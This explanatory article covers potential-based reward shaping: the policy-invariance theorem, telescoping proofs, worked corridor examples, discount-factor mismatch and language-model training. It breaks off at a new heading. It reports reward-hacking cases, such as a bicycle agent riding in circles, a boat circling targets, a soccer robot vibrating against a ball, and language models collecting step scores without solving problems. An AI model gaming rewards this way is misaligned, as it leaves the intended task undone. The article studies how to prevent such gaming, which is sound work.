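# Potential-based reward shaping: telescoping differences, the discount factor, and the double-counting of prefix scores in long outputs

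## Rewards, returns and the problem of sparse feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make the choices that earn the most reward. A reward is a number that the designer attaches to an event, such as a point for winning a game. If rewards come rarely, the agent learns slowly, so designers often add smaller rewards for partial progress, a practice called reward shaping. The agent may then learn to collect the extra rewards and neglect the task. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) set out potential-based reward shaping, which does not change which behaviour is best. The same problem now arises when developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on long written solutions.

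### The decision process

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, the situations in which the agent chooses; actions, the choices available to it; transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action; and a reward for every transition. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action.

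The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) use a chain of cells with a goal at the right-hand end. A version with four cells is enough to show all the vocabulary. The cells are the states. The agent starts in cell 1 and can move left or right, except in cell 1, where it can only move right. Each move between cells gives a reward of −1. The move from cell 4 into the goal gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode, which is one complete run from start to finish.

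A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. The return is what the agent tries to maximise: the sum of all rewards in the episode, each multiplied by the discount factor γ (a number from 0 to 1) once for every step that has passed. Writing r₀ for the reward of the first action, r₁ for that of the second and so on to the end of the episode,

G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

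With γ = 1, an agent that walks straight to the goal has a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. With γ = 0.99, the same walk has a return of about 94, mostly because the final reward of 100 is multiplied by 0.99³.

The return-to-go, Gₜ, is the return from step t onward, with discounting restarted at t. It satisfies the recursion Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. On the straight walk with γ = 1, the return-to-go from cell 3 is 99, because it excludes the two points already lost.

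The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return-to-go from that state under a given policy. For example, cell 1 is worth 97 to an agent that always moves right, but only 85 to an agent that flips a fair coin in cells 2, 3 and 4, because that agent needs sixteen moves on average to reach the goal.

The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

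Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state. In cell 2, for an agent that otherwise always moves right, moving right is worth −1 + 99 = 98 and moving left is worth −1 + 97 = 96. A best, or optimal, policy takes in every state an action whose Q is highest when the agent also plays optimally from then on. Only the comparison between actions in the same state affects the choice; the absolute size of the numbers does not.

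The discount factor γ sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. With γ = 1, a reward counts in full however late it comes, and the total is guaranteed to be finite only if episodes end. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.00004. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), known as the effective horizon, which is 100 when γ = 0.99 and 1,000 when γ = 0.999. The horizon is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still count; when γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps supply only 63 per cent of the total.

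### Writing text as a decision process

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the standard formulation of this process as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far (the prefix), and the action is the next token. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, typically 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). Transitions are deterministic because the chosen token is always added to the end of the text.

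An episode ends when the model emits a stop token or the text reaches a length limit. Rewards are usually not discounted. Han and Hu use no discounting, and *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on estimating state values for language models, also sets γ = 1.

Because every action makes the text longer, no state can recur within an episode. The agent in the chain can return to cell 2 repeatedly, but a model that has written 50 tokens cannot return to the state it was in after 49. Each state also has exactly one history, so the states form a tree with the prompt at its root. Two solutions that make the same points in a different order occupy different states throughout, even if a reader would call them equivalent.

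An action need not be a single token. For mathematical or logical problems, it is often more convenient to treat a whole reasoning step, such as a sentence or a line of working, as one action. This choice changes what the discount factor means. At γ = 0.99 per reasoning step, a reward twenty steps ahead keeps 82 per cent of its value. If those steps run to 2,000 tokens and the same discount applies per token, the reward keeps almost none of its value.

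Rewards for text are either outcome rewards, given once for the finished answer, or process rewards, given for intermediate steps. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) uses an outcome reward: a verifier gives the completed response 1 or 0, and every earlier token gets zero. *TDRM* (2025), a paper on training reward models for reasoning, combines the two kinds, with a process reward at each step and an outcome reward at the last. Step scores come from a process reward model (PRM), typically a second neural network that reads a partial solution and returns a number for how well it is going.

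### Why one reward at the end makes learning slow

An outcome reward is given only for what the designer wants, but the agent gets no reward to learn from until it succeeds. Martin (2004), in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm*, points out that for complex problems, a random initial policy may have a vanishingly small chance of ever reaching the goal. The same problem arises in text generation. If a proof takes twenty steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability 0.8, about one attempt in 87 earns the reward, and if the proof takes forty steps, about one in 7,500 does.

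Even after an agent reaches the goal, its estimates for earlier choices can take several more attempts to change. Suppose that moves between cells in the four-cell chain now give no reward, so the only reward is the 100 at the goal. Sarsa, a standard learning algorithm, keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. In its simplest form, it shifts the estimate for each move towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next move. If all estimates start at zero, the first arrival at the goal changes only the estimate for moving right from cell 4. The second arrival can change the estimate for cell 3, and the estimate for cell 1 can't change until at least the fourth. This delay is serious in a task with thousands of steps, although some variants of the algorithm update earlier estimates faster.

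Language models mostly learn by a different method, the policy gradient. The training program samples some answers and then adjusts the probability of each token in them in proportion to the return-to-go from that token. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, shows that when the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, the return-to-go is the same for every token. If a correct solution spends 300 tokens on unproductive steps before reaching the right idea, the update gives those tokens the same weight as the tokens that express the idea. The difference emerges only over many samples, because unproductive steps also appear in answers that fail. If all the sampled answers fail, every reward is zero, and so is the basic update.

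This is the problem of credit assignment, and it gets worse with length. Jang counts the terms in the variance of the update, which measures its noise. A text of T tokens contributes T terms for single tokens and T(T − 1)/2 for pairs. In the worst case, where the pairs reinforce one another, the variance grows with the square of the length.

Intermediate rewards help with both difficulties. They give the agent something to learn from before its first complete success, and they allow the update to differ between parts of an episode. A token's return-to-go includes only the rewards that come after it, so a bad middle no longer gets credit for a good opening. Jang concludes that step-by-step rewards would greatly reduce the noise if anyone knew how to specify them well. Specifying them is hard because whether the code passes its tests depends on the whole program, and nobody has a dependable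 way to score a single token. People who score intermediate work therefore usually score whole sentences.

Shaping is older than machine learning. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues) traces the word to experimental psychology and to B. F. Skinner, who found that to train a rat to push a lever he had to reward any movement towards it. If only the push itself were rewarded, the rat might take a very long time to earn its first reward by accident.

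### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used Sarsa to train an agent both to keep a simulated bicycle upright and to ride it to a particular place. Martin's later version of the task shows why it suits shaping well. The goal is a kilometre away. The agent observes the bicycle's lean, the handlebar angle, the rate at which each is changing, and the direction of the goal. It chooses how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight, while random jitter disturbs the rider. A lean of more than 12 degrees counts as a fall and ends the run. An untrained agent falls long before it has ridden a kilometre, so if it were rewarded only at the goal, it would learn nothing for a long time.

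In their first experiments Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal. They did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, and in the passage that Klassen quotes they see why: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". (Retellings vary. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, have the bicycle circling the goal.)

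The bicycle earns reward on the half of each circle that brings it closer to the goal, and loses none on the half that takes it away again. If the reward were proportional to the metres gained, each lap of a circle with a 50-metre radius would earn the reward for about 100 metres of progress. Ten laps would earn as much as riding a full kilometre straight to the goal, and an eleventh would earn more. The agent had therefore learned the task that the rewards defined.

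Klassen reproduces the fault in the chain example by adding 3 to the reward for each rightward move between cells. A rightward move then earns 2, and a leftward move still earns −1. With γ = 1, the straight walk returns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106, but each round trip between two cells adds another point. An agent that makes a thousand round trips between cells 1 and 2 before finishing collects 1,106, and further trips always increase the return.

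Discounting can hide this problem from a designer who tries the extra reward only at γ = 0.99. At that value, pacing forever from cell 1 is worth about 51 and the straight walk about 103, so the agent takes the straight walk. Pacing becomes worth more than the walk when γ rises just above 0.995.

In a larger task, a discount factor of 0.99 gives no such protection. Harutyunyan and colleagues built a simplified bicycle problem on a 20-by-20 grid, with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. The goal carried a positive reward, and each move right or down, towards the goal, earned an extra point. An episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agent with the extra points got worse as training went on, because it found a cycle that kept earning them. With γ = 0.99, the discounted extra points from stepping right and left forever total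 about 50, while those from a direct route of 38 moves total about 32. The cycle is therefore worth more than reaching the goal if the goal reward is below roughly 27.

The same thing has happened in tasks that were not designed to demonstrate it. Marklund and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course, and it drove in circles through the same ones without completing the lap. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent whose reward function came from human feedback climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

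Their analysis identifies two features that make a task vulnerable: the goal has a large reward but the agent cannot visit it often, and the agent can visit some stepping stone on the way any number of times. In their three-state example, a stepping-stone reward one-twentieth the size of the goal's keeps the agent there permanently, provided that the goal's reward is large and returning to the goal takes long enough. Staying there is the worst policy under the true rewards. The bicycle task has both features, because the ride ends at the goal and the agent has room to circle anywhere. A language model cannot literally circle, because text has no states to revisit, but models trained on step scores have found other ways to collect those scores without solving the problem.

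Making the extra reward smaller does not fix the problem in the bicycle example. When γ = 1, if the extra rewards add up to more than zero over a loop, a path that ends where it began, then enough laps will earn more than reaching the goal. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that are not potential-based. Potential-based rewards always sum to zero around a loop when γ = 1.

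## Why a difference of potentials leaves the best policy unchanged

In the four-cell chain, an extra 3 points for every rightward move made pacing back and forth earn more than reaching the goal. Klassen fixes this by also subtracting 3 points for every leftward move. A rightward move between cells then earns 2 points and a leftward move −4, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did without the extra rewards. A simple way to get this balance is to give each cell a number, called its potential (0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right), and add the change in potential to the reward for each move, so that the agent loses on the way back whatever extra reward it gained on the way up.

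### The theorem and its two halves

Ng, Harada and Russell turned this bookkeeping into a general rule that also works with discounting. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

and the agent trains on the task's own reward plus F. The action does not appear on the right-hand side, so two actions that lead to the same next state earn the same shaping reward.

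The theorem has a sufficiency half and a necessity half. The sufficiency half is that if F has this form, the shaped task has the same optimal policies as the original for any potential, transition probabilities and task rewards. The optimal policies stay the same even if the designer is badly wrong about which states are promising.

The potential-based form is also necessary to guarantee that the best policy stays the same. If no Φ produces F, then there exist transition probabilities and a task reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original, according to the restatement of the theorem in *Robusta* (2021), a paper on choosing input features for classifiers.

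The γ in F must be the same as the γ in the return, or the terms in the proof below do not cancel. If the task never ends, γ must be below 1 and the potentials must be bounded. If episodes end, the standard condition is that the final state has zero potential. With γ = 1, Klassen also assumes that every policy eventually reaches the end.

### Adding up the shaping rewards

The shorter proof of sufficiency adds up the shaping rewards along a trajectory, the sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that the agent passes through. Over three steps, with each reward discounted as in the return, the sum is

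[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

Multiplying out the brackets gives

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). This cancellation of the middle terms is telescoping, and after T steps it leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In a task without an end, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and takes the first term with it. In an episode that ends with a potential of zero, the first term is zero anyway. Either way,

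shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀).

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, complete the proof by noting that the initial state does not depend on the policy. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies does not change. The identity holds on each trajectory, so it also holds for the average over random trajectories. If the starting state is random, the average of Φ(s₀) is still the same for all policies.

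The word "potential" comes from physics. The gravitational energy a walker gains between two points on a hill depends on their heights and not on the path, so a walker who returns to the starting point has gained no energy overall. Jenner and his co-authors make the analogy precise by developing a version of vector calculus with a discount factor, in which the shaping reward is the gradient of the potential.

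### A worked example: three cells and a goal

An agent starts in cell A of a corridor with three cells, A, B and C, and a goal beyond C. It can only step right from A, but can step left or right from B and C. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. No other move gives a reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A designer who knows roughly where the goal is sets the potential to 0.5 in A, 0.7 in B, 0.9 in C and 0 at the goal.

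| Move | Shaping reward | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| C to B | 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |
| C to goal | 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |

On the direct route, A-B-C-goal, the agent collects the task reward on its third move, so the unshaped return is 0.9² = 0.81. The discounted shaping rewards sum to 0.13 + 0.099 − 0.729 = −0.5, so the shaped return is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

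If the agent turns back once, along A-B-A-B-C-goal, the task reward arrives on the fifth move and is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656. The discounted shaping rewards again sum to −0.5 (0.13 − 0.225 + 0.105 + 0.080 − 0.590), so the shaped return is 0.156. Shaping lowers both routes' returns by Φ(A) = 0.5, so the direct route is ahead by 0.154 with or without it.

In the last column, the agent now gets less for reaching the goal (0.10) than for stepping from A to B (0.13). It still can't gain by repeating the step from A to B, because it loses 0.25 each time it steps back to A.

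### Why loops stop paying

A round trip from A to B and back earns a shaping reward of 0.13 + 0.9 × (−0.25) = −0.095. In general, a loop of n steps that starts and ends in state s earns (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s). With γ = 1 this is zero, a property the bicycle's rewards lacked. With γ below 1 it is usually nonzero, with the opposite sign to Φ(s).

A loop can earn a positive shaping reward if the potentials are negative. Suppose the designer lowers the potentials of A, B and C by 1, to −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1, and keeps the goal at 0. Stepping from A to B now earns 0.23 and stepping back earns −0.15, so the discounted round trip earns 0.23 − 0.135 = 0.095. An agent that paces forever repeats this gain every two steps, discounted by a further factor of 0.81 each time, for a total of 0.5. Unlike the bicycle's circling, this pacing is still worse than going straight to the goal. The agent that walks to the goal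 also collects 0.5 in shaping, because every trajectory from A collects −Φ(A), and it receives the task reward of 0.81 as well, for a total of 1.31.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward at all. Moves within a cycle can earn positive shaping rewards, as they do here, but no policy can raise its shaped return by looping, because shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return.

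Another standard example of bad shaping is a soccer robot that gets a reward for touching the ball. In Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024), the robot vibrates against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. Replacing this reward with a difference of potentials removes the incentive. Let Φ be 1 while the robot is in contact with the ball and 0 otherwise. Making contact then gives a reward of γ, and losing contact gives −1, which is discounted to −γ if it happens on the next step. These rewards cancel, so the robot gains no shaping reward by vibrating.

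### The same result from action values

The trajectory argument compares whole policies. An alternative proof works with action values and shows what happens to the choice inside each state. It starts from the Bellman equation, which the values of an optimal agent satisfy:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ].

Here E is the average over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. This is the earlier formula for Q, with the value of the best next action in place of V(s′).

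Klassen's slides go through the algebra. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again. Because Φ(s′) is the same for every a′, the subtracted copy can go inside the maximum:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ].

The first three terms on the right are the shaped reward, r + F. The expression Q\* − Φ appears on the left and again inside the maximum. With Q̂ as a name for it, the equation becomes

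Q̂(s, a) = E[ r + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. When γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, a Bellman equation has only one bounded solution, so Q̂ must be the optimal action value of the shaped task:

shaped Q\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s).

The amount subtracted depends on the state and not on the action. Every action in a state moves down (or up) by the same amount, and the best one stays best. The corridor, with its first set of potentials, gives these values:

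| State | Action | Original Q\* | Potential | Shaped Q\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| B | right | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| B | left | 0.729 | 0.7 | 0.029 |
| C | right | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| C | left | 0.81 | 0.9 | −0.09 |

In B, moving right beats moving left by 0.171 in both columns. In the original task, C is the most valuable cell and A the least. Shaping reverses that order, but this doesn't change the best policy, because the agent never has to choose between an action in A and an action in C.

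The same subtraction works for any fixed policy. Klassen concludes from this that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. If training stops at a policy whose shaped return is 0.01 below the best possible, its original return is also 0.01 below its best. The theorem would be much less useful without this property, since training on a large task rarely finds the exact optimum.

The derivation also shows why the potential must not depend on the action. Some researchers use potentials of the form Φ(s, a), which can express advice such as "turn left here". Such a potential shifts the values of a state's actions by different amounts, so their ranking can change. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that adding Φ(s, a) back to the action values during training corrects this.

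### When no potential fits

The necessity half of the theorem has a short proof by counterexample. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) extends the theorem to games with several players, where Nash equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) replace optimal policies. Its counterexample follows the 1999 proof and has only three states.

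From state 1 the agent can go directly to state 3, where nothing more happens, or it can go there by way of state 2. Add up the discounted extra rewards on each route, and let Δ be the amount by which the route through state 2 earns more:

Δ = F(1, 2) + γF(2, 3) − F(1, 3).

If Δ were zero for every choice of states 1 and 2, then F would be potential-based, with Φ(s) = −F(s, 3). So if F is not potential-based, Δ differs from zero for some pair of states. We can then set the task's own rewards to Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for the indirect route. When Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 in the original task. The extra rewards add Δ more to the indirect route than to the direct one, so the indirect route is better by Δ/2 in the shaped task. When Δ is negative, the routes swap roles.

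For instance, suppose a designer adds a flat bonus of 1 for reaching a checkpoint, state 2. Then Δ = 1. If the direct route is worth 0.5 and the route through the checkpoint is worth nothing without the bonus, the agent goes through the checkpoint to collect the bonus and gives up the 0.5.

In the proof, the critic chooses the task after seeing the extra reward, so the result does not imply that every reward without a potential does harm in every task. Bahrpeyma finds that people sometimes read the necessity half as a ban on all other useful shaping signals, but it means only that no other form is safe for all transition dynamics. Ng and colleagues make the same qualification in their 1999 abstract, warning that changing the reward in some other way can make the agent learn a worse policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the task.

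In the corridor, a shaping reward of −1 for every leftward move and 0 for every rightward move is such an exception. Moving left was already the worse choice everywhere, so the best policy is still to walk right. But no potential produces this penalty. The move from C to the goal earns no shaping reward, so Φ(C) must be 0. The moves from B to C and from A to B earn none either, so Φ(B) and Φ(A) must also be 0. With all potentials at 0, leftward moves would earn 0 instead of −1.

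The penalty is safe only because the designer knows where the reward is. If there were a prize of 2 to the left of A, an agent in B should go left, because the return is 1.8 there and 0.9 on the right. But the penalties for two leftward moves total 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, which reduces the return on the left to −0.1, so the agent goes right.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes every change to the rewards that leaves the optimal actions unchanged in one fixed environment. The designer can choose any function Ψ as the new value of each state, then set the rewards so that the expected sum of the reward and the discounted Ψ of the next state equals Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal before in state s, and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. This allows far more changes than potential shaping,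 but it requires the designer to know which actions are optimal, and a designer who knew that would have little need for shaping.

More realistically, the designer knows some facts about how the environment works, but not all of them. In a maze, for example, the agent can only move to neighbouring squares. The three-state counterexample may need a jump from one end of the maze to the other, which the maze rules out, so a designer could hope that other rewards are also safe there.

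*Calculus on MDPs*, by Jenner and colleagues, considers a designer who knows only that certain transitions are impossible, such as one who is unsure where the walls of a maze are or how often the agent slips. The designer wants an extra reward that is safe for all task rewards and all dynamics that respect those limits. The paper shows that, with γ below 1, potential shaping with bounded potentials is still the only form that qualifies, provided that wherever a state has two possible successors, one action can lead to one of them and a different action to the other. The necessity half of the shaping theorem therefore applies more widely in practice than the original proof established.

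### The true value function as a potential

Every potential leaves the best policy unchanged, even a useless one, so this guarantee doesn't help us choose one. Ng and colleagues proposed aiming for V\*, the value of each state under the best policy. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the optimal value of each state, so if Φ(s) = V\*(s), the optimal value of every state in the shaped task is V\*(s) − V\*(s) = 0. They chose this target because a function that is zero everywhere is easy to learn.

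In the corridor, V\* is 0.81 in A, 0.9 in B and 1 in C. With these numbers as potentials, the shaped reward for every rightward move is zero, including the move into the goal, where the task reward of 1 cancels a shaping reward of −1. Stepping back from B earns −0.171 and stepping back from C earns −0.19. These are the amounts by which moving left is worse in the long run, and the agent now learns them from a single move, without having to look ahead. Lu and colleagues show the same result algebraically. With V\* as the potential, the value of an action in the shaped task is its expected immediate reward.

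Parr illustrates the gain with value iteration, a method for computing V\* when the transitions and rewards are known. The method usually starts with a guess of zero for every state, and each pass applies the Bellman equation once to every state. In the unshaped corridor, the first pass finds the value of C, the second finds the value of B, and the third finds the value of A. In the shaped corridor, the guess of zero is already correct, so the method converges in one pass.

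As Lu and colleagues point out, computing V\* takes full knowledge of the transitions and rewards, so anyone who had it would already have solved the task. A designer can only hope to approximate it. In Parr's example, an agent has to keep a pole balanced on a cart and is penalized if the pole falls. Without shaping, all positions short of a fall look alike to the agent until it has traced the penalty back from the fall. With a potential equal to minus the pole's angle from upright, the agent learns early that tipping is bad.

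Ng and colleagues built their approximations from rough estimates of the remaining distance. Klassen describes one of their test tasks, a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, a reward of −1 per step and no discounting. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. From most squares the random moves cancel out on average, so an attempted step towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress. The estimated value of a square is therefore the negative of its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, or −12.5 for a square ten steps away.

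A harder version required the agent to pick up four flags in order before going to the goal. Here the potential used the number of subgoals already completed, n, out of five, and a rough estimate t of the number of steps to the goal:

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5.

The formula treats the five stages as equally long and places the agent halfway through the current one, regardless of where it actually stands between two flags. Such an error, or a much worse one, can waste the agent's effort and slow it down, but it doesn't change the best policy. Parr adds that for simple learners that keep a table of values, the shaping reward has the same effect as starting the table at Φ.

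### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Policy invariance is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which takes demonstrations, perhaps by a human expert, and searches for a reward function that explains them. Skalse and his co-authors asked how much about the reward would remain unknown even with unlimited data. Part of the answer follows from the 1999 theorem. Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping have the same optimal policies, so an observer cannot tell from any amount of optimal behaviour which one the agent is maximising.

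The corridor agent's walk from A to the goal fits the original rewards and the shaped ones equally well. The original rewards give 1 for reaching the goal and nothing elsewhere. The shaped rewards give 0.13 for reaching B, 0.11 for reaching C and 0.10 for reaching the goal, with a penalty for every step back. Someone who took the shaped rewards as a list of the agent's aims would conclude that it cares most about getting to B. Watching the agent in a differently built corridor would not show which rewards it gets, because potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the transitions.

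Optimal behaviour in a single environment narrows down the reward even less, because it is also compatible with every reward that one can construct with a function Ψ, as described above. If an agent never steps left, its behaviour doesn't show how much reward it would lose by stepping left.

An agent's mistakes reveal more about its reward than its best policy does. Skalse and colleagues consider a "Boltzmann-rational" agent, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β(Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s))), so larger errors are rarer than smaller ones. The number β sets how reliably it picks the best action. In cell B, with β = 10, the agent steps left about once for every five or six steps to the right, and an observer can work out the gap of 0.171 from that ratio. A penalty of 1 for moving left would make these steps extremely rare, so the observer could detect it. The observer can't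 detect potential shaping, because it lowers Q\* and V\* by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

One other ambiguity remains in this case. If an action has several possible outcomes, moving reward between them doesn't affect behaviour as long as the action's average reward stays the same. This is riskier than potential shaping when the reward will be used in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both rooms has the same average as a reward of 2 in the first and 0 in the second. In a new building where the action leads to the first room nine times out of ten, the averages are 1 and 1.8, so the best policy may differ. Skalse and colleagues prove that this freedom can leave a learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new transitions differ from the old. Potential shaping doesn't have this risk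 if the discount factor stays the same, because it preserves the best policy under any transitions.

Preference data can reveal the potential, depending on what people compare. When human judges compare complete episodes that begin in the same state, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from both returns, so no judgement changes. Fragments of episodes can start and end anywhere, so shaping can change which of two fragments is better. Under the original corridor rewards, the move from C to the goal (1) is better than the move from A to B (0). Under the shaped rewards, it is slightly worse (0.10 against 0.13). Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible transition. Their proof assumes unlimited data and judges whose errors follow a known Boltzmann formula, which real judges will match only roughly.

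Hidden shaping also makes it harder to compare two learned reward functions, because they may assign quite different numbers to every move and still lead to the same best policy. Jenner and colleagues therefore give a rule for picking one standard form from each family of rewards that differ only by shaping. Researchers can convert both rewards to their standard forms before measuring how far apart they are.

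## How the discount factor makes or breaks the cancellation

The shaping theorem holds only if the γ in the shaping reward equals the γ in the return. A designer can easily break this condition by accident by rewarding progress with the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is correct only when γ = 1. If training discounts the return, the middle terms of the sum no longer cancel. The same mistake can happen when a language model writes the reward function. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), the generated rewards did not enforce the discount correction, so they were not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

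### What is left when the two discounts differ

Let g be the discount in the return and k the discount in the shaping reward. The step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ then earns kΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ), and the return multiplies this by gᵗ. Over T steps, every state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum. When the agent arrives in sₜ it gains kΦ(sₜ), with weight gᵗ⁻¹. When it leaves, one step later, it loses Φ(sₜ), with weight gᵗ. Together these make

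k·gᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ) − gᵗΦ(sₜ) = (k − g)·gᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ).

The agent never arrives in the starting state (except by coming back to it later) and never leaves the final one, so each of those contributes a single term. The whole sum is

−Φ(s₀) + k·gᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T) + (k − g)·Σ gᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ), with t running from 1 to T − 1.

The last part is the mismatch term. If k = g, it vanishes and leaves only the two end terms from the previous section. Otherwise, it depends on every state the agent passes through, and therefore on the policy.

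We can also see what the wrong discount does from a single step:

kΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [gΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (k − g)Φ(s′).

The bracketed term is the correct shaping reward, which does not change the best policy. The remaining term adds (k − g)Φ(s′) to the reward every time the agent enters s′. With positive potentials, a k above g therefore rewards the agent for lingering in high-potential states. A k below g penalizes it for being there, which favours avoiding those states or ending the episode sooner. Negative potentials reverse both effects.

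Even a small difference between the shaping discount k and the return discount g can have a large effect, because the bonus accumulates. An agent that enters a state with potential Φ and stays there forever collects a total bonus of (k − g)Φ/(1 − g). With k = 1 and g = 0.99, the total is Φ. If the return has no discount (g = 1), the total grows without limit. With k = 0.99, for example, a thousand steps at potential Φ reduce the return by 10Φ.

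Under mismatched shaping, the overall level of the potential also matters. With correct shaping, adding a constant c to the potential of every state except the final one lowers every policy's return by c and changes nothing else. The mismatch also adds (k − g)c for every intermediate state, so an arbitrary choice of zero point rewards or penalizes long episodes.

The two discounts can also mismatch when one applies per token and the other per step. Suppose the return discounts every token, but the designer computes potentials only at the ends of reasoning steps. A step of n tokens multiplies everything after it by gⁿ, so if its shaping reward is credited at the start of the step, the correct k is gⁿ. With g = 0.999 and a step of 100 tokens, k should be about 0.905, so using 0.999 for the whole step sets it too high.

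### Lingering in the corridor

The corridor from the previous section has cells A, B and C, a goal worth 1, and a discount of 0.9. Suppose the potentials are ten times larger than before: 5 in A, 7 in B, 9 in C and still 0 at the goal. The designer uses plain differences as the shaping reward, so k = 1 and g = 0.9. Each step forward between cells gives a reward of 2, and each step back gives −2. The move into the goal gives a shaping reward of −9 and the task reward of 1, for a total of −8.

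An agent that paces between A and B forever earns 2 − 1.8 + 1.62 − 1.458 + …, which adds up to about 1.05. An agent that walks to the goal earns 2 + 1.8 − 6.48 = −2.68. Pacing therefore gives the higher total, although it never earns any task reward.

| Behaviour | Unshaped return | With plain differences | With correct shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.81 | −2.68 | −4.19 |
| Pace between A and B for ever | 0 | 1.05 | −5 |
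| Walk to B, then pace between B and C for ever | 0 | 2.95 | −5 |

Pacing increases the agent's return because each gain comes one step before the matching loss, which is discounted by an extra factor of 0.9. The agent does even better pacing between B and C, where the potentials are higher. Going to the goal would lose it 9 points at once, and the task reward is too small to make up for that. Correct shaping subtracts 5 from the return of every behaviour, so finishing stays ahead by the original 0.81.

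With the original, smaller potentials, plain differences happen to do no harm in this corridor, because walking to the goal earns about 0.46 and pacing between B and C earns only 0.29. Pacing earns more once the designer multiplies the potentials by about 1.26, whereas under correct shaping no multiplier would have this effect. A mistaken discount can therefore go unnoticed until somebody scales up the shaping to speed up learning.

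### Charging the agent for time

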